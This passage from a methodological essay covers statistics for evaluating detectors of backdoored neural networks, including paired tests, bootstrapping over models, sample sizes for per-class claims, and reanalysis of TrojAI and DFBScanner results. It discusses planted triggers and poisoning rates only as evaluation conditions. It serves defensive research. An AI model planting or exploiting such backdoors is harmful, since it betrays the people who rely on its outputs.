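The results on the other datasets strengthen the case somewhat. With the new version of MM-BD, the pass rate rose from 76% to 86% on clean traffic-sign models and from 78% to 88% on models for the 40-class photo collection. Over all three datasets, the original raised 30 false alarms in 150 runs and the new version raised 15. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If each model received the same verdict on every run, the comparison would be between 6 and 3 flagged models out of 30, and a gap that large would occur by chance 47% of the time. The actual probability is somewhere between the two and depends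 on per-model results that only the researchers have. Still, the new version raised fewer false alarms on all three sets of models, which is better evidence than one set could give.

### Comparing two detectors on the same models

Fisher's test assumes independent samples, but both detectors inspected the same models. Some models are hard for every detector, and comparing the two detectors model by model cancels out much of that shared difficulty. Miller explains that this pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance, so it helps whenever the detectors tend to succeed on the same models.

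McNemar's test is the usual paired method for yes/no results. It ignores the models on which the two detectors agree, because they don't show which detector is better. If the detectors are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any remaining model.

Suppose detector A is right about 12 of 20 backdoored models and detector B about 18. The table shows two ways this could happen.

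| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12 | 10 |
| Only A right | 0 | 2 |
| Only B right | 6 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 |
| McNemar's p-value | 0.031 | 0.109 |

In the first case, the detectors disagree on six models, and B is right about all of them. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031. In the second case, they disagree on ten models, and B is right about eight. Ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly with probability 2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.109. Fisher's test gives 0.065 in both cases because it uses only the totals. Readers can't properly judge the difference between the detectors if a paper reports only "60%" and "90%".

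If two detectors disagree on five models and the same detector is right each time, the p-value is 0.0625, so reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least six such disagreements. With ten models, a detector that is right about all ten is therefore not significantly better than one that is right about five.

The same test works with several runs per model. For each model, the evaluator notes which detector raised fewer false alarms, and drops the ties. The new version of MM-BD had five fewer false alarms in total on the CIFAR-10 models. If it did worse on none of them, it did better on at most five, which gives a p-value of 0.0625 at best. If it did worse on one model, the best possible split is seven to one, with a p-value of 0.07. This test therefore could not have given a significant result on these ten models, however the false alarms were distributed among them.

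When only totals are public, a reader has to use an unpaired test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, did this for nine language models ranked by their accuracy on 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Tables of detectors need a similar correction. Ten detectors form 45 pairs, so at a 5% threshold about two pairs per attack would differ significantly by chance even if all ten detectors were equally good.

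A non-significant gap doesn't show that two detectors are equally good either. To claim that, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. Knopov and Shvai calculated that an earlier study, which compared two ways of training a network with two runs each, would have had about a 3% chance of showing that the methods' ROC-AUCs were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

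### Resampling whole models

An evaluator who has the individual results can use the bootstrap to estimate an interval without knowing r. The evaluator draws ten models at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the false-positive rate from all five verdicts for each model drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the calculated rates form the interval. Drawing whole models preserves any similarity between a model's five verdicts, whereas drawing individual verdicts would treat all 50 as independent.

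The table applies both versions to the seven false alarms of the original MM-BD, under two invented distributions over the ten models.

| Distribution of the seven false alarms | Interval from resampling runs (%) | Interval from resampling models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of seven models | 6 to 24 | 8 to 20 |
| Five on one model, two on another | 6 to 24 | 0 to 34 |

Resampling the runs gives the same interval in both rows because it ignores which model each alarm came from. Resampling the models gives a much wider interval when all the alarms came from two models.

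Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of two training methods, with several trained networks per method. When the networks differed strongly, 95% intervals calculated by resampling only the test images contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding networks didn't help. Resampling the networks as well as the images raised that share to 84% with two networks per method and to 94% or 95% with five to eight.

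Yes/no verdicts on ten models are harder for the bootstrap than those smoothly varying scores. If a detector raises no false alarms, every resample has none either, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, while the exact interval extends to 31%. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) notes that resampling whole groups performed poorly in existing simulations when there were few groups. Krishnamachari warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than about eight units. Formulas that adjust the standard error for grouping also do poorly with few groups. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50, and with 11 to 20, tests that should give a false result 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

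The bootstrap also can't include a kind of model the evaluator never sampled. Knopov and Shvai examined a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority were much worse. A random sample of ten will include none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time. If one clean model in 20 reliably causes a false alarm, most evaluations with ten clean models will miss the problem.

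For ten or twenty models, the safest simple approach is to reduce each model to one verdict, such as the first run's or the majority verdict across runs, and calculate the exact interval from those verdicts. The interval then applies to the detector when it is used with the same rule for choosing a verdict. The bootstrap becomes more useful with several dozen models.

### Which variation an error bar covers

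Three things can change a detection rate when someone repeats an evaluation, and each calls for a different error bar.

| Source of variation | What the evaluator repeats | What the error bar describes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector seeds | The inspection of the same models | How steady the verdicts on these models are |
| Trained models | Training with new seeds, same recipe | How far the rate may be from the recipe's true rate |
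| Attack settings | The whole evaluation with other triggers, poisoning rates or source classes | How much the rate depends on the attack |

An evaluator might run a detector five times on the same ten models and report the mean and standard deviation of the detection rate. If the detector classifies each model the same way every time, the standard deviation is zero, even if the rate on ten new models would be very different.

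Variation between attacks is often the largest source of uncertainty. On the eight all-to-one attacks that Yang and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 models, the original MM-BD's strict detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 72%. If each of the 80 models counts as a single result, the standard error of that average is about three percentage points for new models with the same eight attacks. If the eight were a random sample of all possible attacks, the standard error would be about 13 points. But researchers choose attacks that are well known or difficult, not a random sample, so neither standard error measures how far 72% might be from the average over the attacks a buyer might face. Reporting each attack's rate separately, with its own interval, is more informative.

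The length of an error bar also depends on which statistic it represents. Krishnamachari distinguishes the standard deviation (how much individual units vary), the standard error (how precisely their average is known) and the confidence interval (a range for the true value). In the invented case where two models cause all seven false alarms, the average false-positive rate is 14%. The standard deviation between models is 33 points, the standard error is 10, and the usual 95% interval for the average of ten values extends 23 points either way, so its lower end is below zero. Readers can't tell from a caption with only "14 ± 10" which statistic the 10 is.

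The tables by Yang and colleagues have no error bars, and each percentage combines variation between models with variation between detector seeds. Readers could separate the two if the evaluator published the number of correct verdicts on each of the ten models behind each entry. If the evaluator also identified the models, readers could make paired comparisons between detectors.

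## Why conclusions about single classes need many more models

Most evaluations have very few models with any given class as the target, and only those models show how well a detector finds that target. If a detector fails when the target is class 3, for example, an owner would want to know, because an attacker who learned of it could choose class 3. Such a failure is plausible, since Yang and colleagues attribute some misses to rival classes with strong natural features. If they are right, some targets should be harder to find than others.

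### How often class 3 is the target

Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack and chose the targets at random. With ten classes, the probability that any given class is never the target is 0.9^10, or 35%, so on average 3.5 of the ten classes are never targeted. A given class has a 39% chance of being the target of exactly one model, and only a 26% chance of being the target of two or more. With the 43 German traffic signs, an average of 43 × (42/43)^10 classes, or about 34, are never targeted by any of the ten models.

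Training more models covers the missing classes slowly, because randomly drawn target classes often repeat. With ten classes, it takes an average of 29 models for every class to be the target at least once, and with 43 classes it takes 187. Even then, a single model provides almost no evidence about the detection rate for its target class. If the detector misses the only model with class 3 as its target, the exact 95% interval for its detection rate on that class runs from 0% to 97.5%.

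### The worst class always looks bad

Suppose the detector finds 80% of backdoors regardless of the target class. If each class has two backdoored models, the detector has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of missing both for a given class. The chance that it misses both for at least one of ten classes is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%. The table gives the chances for larger evaluations of the same detector.

| Models per class | Result | Chance for one class chosen in advance (%) | Chance for at least one of 10 classes (%) | Chance for at least one of 43 classes (%) |
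|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 2 found | 4 | 34 | 83 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 or fewer | 6 | 45 | 92 |
| 10 | 5 of 10 or fewer | 3 | 28 | 76 |
| 20 | 12 of 20 or fewer | 3 | 28 | 75 |

Even with 20 backdoored models for each of ten classes, or 200 in total, there is a 28% chance that some class will appear to have a detection rate of 60% or less. The third column applies only if the evaluator picked the class before seeing the results. An evaluator who picks the worst class afterward needs one of the last two columns.

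The same problem affects any table that divides a small set of models into many groups. *LoRA as Oracle* compares its new detector with three older ones on 15 combinations of architecture and dataset. In most combinations, the error margins for the older detectors are consistent with about six models. *LoRA as Oracle* reports that each older detector "collapses" in at least one combination, and attributes the new detector's lead to its never collapsing.

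A detector that classifies 80% of models correctly in every combination has a 10% chance of scoring 50% or less on a sample of six. Over 15 combinations, it has a 79% chance of scoring that low at least once. The new detector's margins match about 30 models in most combinations, and with that many, such a low score would almost never happen by chance. The new detector's worst result would therefore tend to look better than the others' even if all four detectors were equally good.

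Some of the low scores are too extreme for this explanation. MM-BD did not name the right target in any of the six VGG-19 models for traffic signs. If its true rate were 80%, the probability of six failures out of six would be about 1 in 16,000, and the probability of seeing this in at least one of the 15 combinations would be about 1 in 1,000. Another detector, K-Arm, scored 50% with each of the three network designs on CIFAR-100. Each score alone would be weak evidence, but at a true rate of 80%, nine correct answers out of 18 would have a probability of 0.4%.

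### Comparing two classes

To show that class 3 really is harder to detect than class 5, an evaluator needs enough models of each. A standard formula for the number per class is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true detection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of finding the difference. For rates of 80% and 60%, this is

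7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78

or about 80 models for each class. That is enough for one comparison. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and with a simple correction for all of them, the number rises to about 170 per class, or 1,700 models. For 43 classes and 903 pairs, it is about 240 per class. This would take over 10,000 backdoored models, more than all the image classifiers in TrojAI's detection rounds.

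Evaluators need fewer models if they ask a narrower question or look for a larger difference. An evaluator who chose class 3 in advance and compared it with the other nine classes combined would need about 50 models per class. Telling a detection rate of 80% from one of 20% takes about 13 models for each of the two classes.

### Class, trigger and seed

A large difference in detection rate between two target classes may come from something other than the classes, such as the trigger. In the all-to-one tests by Yang and colleagues, the original MM-BD detected every CIFAR-10 backdoor with a chessboard trigger and none with the trigger that reduces the number of colours. Suppose "dog" had been the target in three chessboard models and "cat" in three reduced-colour models. MM-BD would have detected all three "dog" backdoors and none of the "cat" backdoors, even if the target class had no effect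 on detection.

If each class has its own trigger, the effects of class and trigger are confounded. Training 100 more models in the same way will measure the difference between classes more precisely but won't show whether the class or the trigger caused it. Using one seed per class causes a similar problem, because an unlucky training run looks just like a difficult class.

The target class can also change how well the attack works. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a paper on attacks that leave the labels of altered pictures unchanged, reports results for the same trigger and poisoning rate with four different traffic signs as targets. The signs had 1,500, 900, 300 and 150 training pictures, and the attack success rates were 48%, 44%, 2% and 16%, respectively. A detector that missed the third model would have missed a backdoor that rarely worked. Choosing more carefully which pictures to alter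 raised the success rate for the third sign from 2% to 24%, so the low rate depended on the attacker's method as well as the class. Evaluators should therefore report the attack success rate for each target class alongside the detection rate.

Researchers can easily find a reason for a class difference after seeing it. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. The attack success rate was between 84.7% and 85.3% for three target labels, apparently with one model per label. The paper attributes the small difference to class imbalance, since the data contained 12,608 people but only 653 motorbikes. Class imbalance may be the cause, but a new seed could also change the result by half a percentage point, and one model per label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

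One protection is to choose the attack settings at random. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 18 backdoored models for each type of attack, with the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate all chosen at random. For attacks that change an object's label, the target class is random too. This means no class is given its own trigger by design, and the average detection rate covers a variety of attacks. But one class can still get several easy triggers by luck, and with 20 classes, 18 random targets would leave about eight classes untested.

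Another protection is to combine every trigger with every class. *IBD-PSC* (2024), which tests a method for detecting triggered images rather than backdoored models, aims each of three attacks at each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A difference between two classes' averages therefore can't come from the choice of attacks. The method's ROC-AUC was close to 1 throughout, and its standard deviation across cases was generally below 0.02.

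These 30 combinations are good evidence against large class differences because each provides a precise score, whereas a detector's verdict on a model is only right or wrong. Evaluators of model detectors could get some of the same benefit by recording how far the target class's score is from the other classes' scores. Two models that the detector flags may have crossed the threshold by very different margins.

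### Missed as a target or named by mistake

"The detector has trouble with ships" could mean that it misses backdoors that target "ship", or that it names "ship" when the target is something else. The evidence for each comes from different models. The table is an invented example with three classes and 20 models for each target, plus 20 clean models.

| True target | Detector names "cat" | Detector names "ship" | Detector names "truck" | Detector passes the model |
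|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Ship | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| None (clean) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The strict detection rate for "ship" is 19 out of 20, or 95%, the highest of the three classes. But a detector that always output "ship" would score 100% on this class, and this detector also outputs "ship" for 11 of the 40 models with another target and 4 of the 20 clean models. It seems biased towards "ship" whether or not there is a trigger, so some of the 19 correct detections may be luck.

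The detection rate for backdoors targeting "cat" is 60%, which makes the class seem difficult. In five of the eight failures, however, the detector named "ship", so the cause may lie in the ship class, and a method that suppresses a rival class's natural features might help. An evaluator who reported only detection rates by target would look for the problem in the cat class.

It is also easier to measure how often a detector wrongly names a class than how often it misses one. With ten classes and ten backdoored models targeting each, evaluators can measure how often the detector misses "ship" on only ten models, but they can measure how often it wrongly names "ship" on the other 90. If it does so in nine of the 90, the exact interval is 5% to 18%. Nine correct detections out of ten give a much wider interval, from 56% to nearly 100%. Evaluators should count clean models separately, because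 flagging a clean model has different consequences from naming the wrong target in a backdoored one.

### Model properties in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI's test team had far more models than most evaluators, but it struggled to find out which kinds of model are hard to judge. Reese and colleagues studied properties such as accuracy, network design and number of classes rather than individual target classes, but they had the same problem of dividing a limited set of models into many groups.

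Each good detector had its own decision tree, which uses yes/no questions about a model's properties to predict whether the detector will judge that model correctly. Shapley values then divide each prediction among the properties to estimate how much each one changes the detector's accuracy. In the fourth image round, the trees used about 30 properties and 288 models, or roughly one model for every three million possible combinations of properties.

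The trees reproduced the detectors' results with an F1 score of 95%. However, the researchers calculated this score on a dataset that included the trees' training examples, and they did not limit the trees' depth. A deep tree can memorise a few hundred models, so the score does not show that the same patterns would appear in new ones.

The next image-classification round, round 11, had 216 test models and gave several different answers.

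| Property | Harder to judge in round 4 | Harder to judge in round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Less accurate models | More accurate models |
| Fog and rain in the training pictures | Lower probability | Higher probability |
| Number of classes | Few classes for one team's detectors, many for the other's | Fewer than 15 classes |
| Network design | Almost no effect | Some effect for certain teams |

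Reese and colleagues suggest that the detectors, the models and the balance of the data had all changed in the 18 months between the rounds. The round 4 analysis covered 14 detectors from two teams, while the round 11 analysis covered 96 from six. Reese and colleagues trust round 11 more because the test team had balanced its models more carefully, for example by controlling fog and rain. To help separate these explanations, they tried to run the old detectors on the new models, but a software upgrade made this impossible. The results may also have differed by chance.

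The direction of an effect can be unclear even within one round. For round 4, Reese and colleagues first write that detection became harder as more of the training pictures contained the trigger, but their summary of the round lists models with fewer such pictures as the difficult ones. Their Shapley calculation averages absolute values, so it gives the size of an effect but not its direction.

### Seventy opinions about one model

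The error bars in this analysis understate the uncertainty of some findings. Round 10 tested object detectors, and the analysis includes the 70 submitted backdoor detectors that were good enough. Their mean accuracy was 94.05% ± 0.68 on models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 74.51% ± 1.16 on the others. The table gives a "model count" of 4,620 for the first group and 5,457 for the second.

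The round had only 144 test models. The two counts add up to 10,077, almost exactly the 10,080 verdicts that 70 detectors would give on 144 models, so they appear to be counts of verdicts. Dividing by 70 gives 66 models in the first group and 78 in the second. The printed margins also match the usual formula for independent verdicts. But many of the 70 detectors were versions of the same program, and two teams supplied 15 each, so the detectors probably often made the same mistakes.

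If all 70 detectors agreed about every model, the effective sample sizes would be 66 and 78, and the margins would grow to about 5.7 and 9.7 percentage points. The true margins lie somewhere in between. The gap of almost 20 points exceeds even the wider margins. In the table, backdoored models were also easier to judge if their training pictures could contain three or more triggers, with an accuracy of 85.60% over about 25 models, compared with 76.74% over about 47 models for the rest. With the wider margins, chance could easily explain this difference.

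The problem is most obvious in round 17, on classifiers that recognise malicious Android apps. Reese and colleagues conclude that models with less than 50% poisoned data were harder to judge. The group behind this conclusion has a "model count" of 20, but 20 detectors took part in the analysis, so the group was almost certainly a single model, which 12 of the 20 detectors got right. The analysis of a later round, on agents that act in a simulated environment, singles out four trigger patterns that each seem to have appeared in one model, which is the same mistake as blaming class 3 for a single miss.

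Some cut-offs also seem to have been chosen from the data, such as a training accuracy of 89.542% in a round on text classifiers. Splitting the models where the gap is largest exaggerates the gap, and ordinary error bars do not account for this. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their data were sparse and that they could not control properties such as accuracy. Their most consistent finding across rounds is that well-known network designs and datasets often make little difference, which is more convincing than any single cut-off.

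### What DFBScanner's benchmark can show

DFBScanner's benchmark comes much closer to having enough models per class to support claims about single classes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* combines every CIFAR-10 class and every German traffic sign with the same ten attacks and six network designs, so each class or sign is the target of 60 models. Each of the 40 TinyImageNet target classes has 28 models, but each handwritten digit has only two.

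The paper reports that DFBScanner performs consistently across classes, but it gives no detection rates for individual classes. The totals still show that DFBScanner detected at least one backdoored model for every target class, because on each dataset it missed fewer models in total than there were for each class. It missed 41 of the 2,580 backdoored traffic-sign models, which included 60 for each sign. On CIFAR-10 it missed 59 of 600, just one fewer than the 60 for each class. On TinyImageNet it missed 20, and there were 28 for each class.

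Smaller differences between classes could go unnoticed. Of the 59 CIFAR-10 misses, 54 were in two of the six network designs. If all ten classes were equally hard, chance alone would give the worst class about nine misses and the best about three, or detection rates of roughly 85% and 95%. With 60 models per class and a correction for testing ten classes, an evaluator would almost certainly notice if one class had a true detection rate of 60% and the others 90%. If the difficult class had a rate of 80% instead, the evaluator would notice less than one time in five.

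These totals may also count every alarm, regardless of which class DFBScanner named. If so, DFBScanner could flag nearly every model whose backdoor targets class 3 and still often name another class.

The researchers fitted DFBScanner's settings to backdoored models that targeted only the first or last class of each collection, which could have favoured those two classes. When they repeated the fitting with randomly chosen targets, the detection rates on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and TinyImageNet changed by at most about one percentage point. The average detection rate therefore seems to depend little on the targets used for fitting, but the average over the 43 traffic-sign classes could hide a change in one of them.

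Even with only one seed for each combination, the benchmark is good evidence that DFBScanner detects every class at least some of the time. It would be better evidence about smaller differences between classes if the results for each model were public.

### Designing an evaluation of classes

An evaluator who cannot train thousands of models can start by assigning target classes equally instead of drawing them at random. With 20 models and ten classes, each class is then the target in two models, whereas random draws would leave out an average of 1.2 classes.

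The next step is to use several triggers for each class and several seeds for each combination. Ten classes, four triggers and two seeds make 80 models. If the true detection rate is about 80%, the 95% margin is about ±9 percentage points for the overall rate but about ±28 points for each class, which has only eight models. The evaluator should therefore test first whether the classes differ at all. One way is to shuffle the verdicts among models with the same trigger thousands of times and count how often the lowest class detection rate is at or below the lowest one observed. This single test avoids the correction needed for comparing all 45 pairs of classes.

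For estimating each class's rate, a hierarchical model combines the class's own results with those of the others. It treats the true class rates as draws from a common distribution. If that distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, the estimate for a class with k detections in n models is

(k + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

where m is the weight of the overall rate, measured in models. It depends on how much the classes truly differ:

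m = overall rate × (1 − overall rate) / s² − 1

where s is the standard deviation of the true class rates. If the overall rate is 80% and s is 10 percentage points, m is 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15. A class with no detections in two models then gets an estimate of 12/17, or 71%. A class with none in 20 models gets 12/35, or 34%. The estimate moves away from the average only as evidence accumulates.

Pooling still requires a value for s, which a small evaluation can't measure well. If s were 20 points instead of 10, m would be 3, and two misses out of two would give an estimate of 48%. The evaluator should try several plausible values and report how much the conclusions change. A class that looks bad only when s is large needs more models. The formula also assumes that the attacks on all classes were comparable, so if each class had its own trigger, pooling can't correct for the differences between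 triggers.

Reese and colleagues recommend that future rounds vary fewer properties, and that evaluators form hypotheses from existing results and then train new models to test them. This approach is especially efficient for single classes. Suppose the detector missed both models with class 3 as their target. The evaluator can write down the hypothesis that the detection rate on class 3 is unusually low, then train ten new models with that target and the same mix of triggers as before. If the true rate is 80%, the chance that the detector finds five or fewer of the ten is only 3%. If the true rate is 20%, that chance is more than 99%. Ten well-chosen models can therefore answer a question that 100 models spread over ten classes might not. This holds only if the evaluator doesn't count the two original misses again.

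Publishing the result for each model would let other researchers do some of this work. A useful file would have one row per model, with its seed, network design, trigger, poisoning rate, source and target classes, attack success rate, class scores and the detector's verdict. TrojAI's analysts used a similar spreadsheet, which listed the detectors' scores for each model beside the source and target classes of its triggers.

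Yang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each of 19 all-to-one and one-to-one attacks, or 190 in all. Each target class had an average of 19 models, but only about one per attack. With results for each model, a reader could compare the classes while allowing for differences between attacks.
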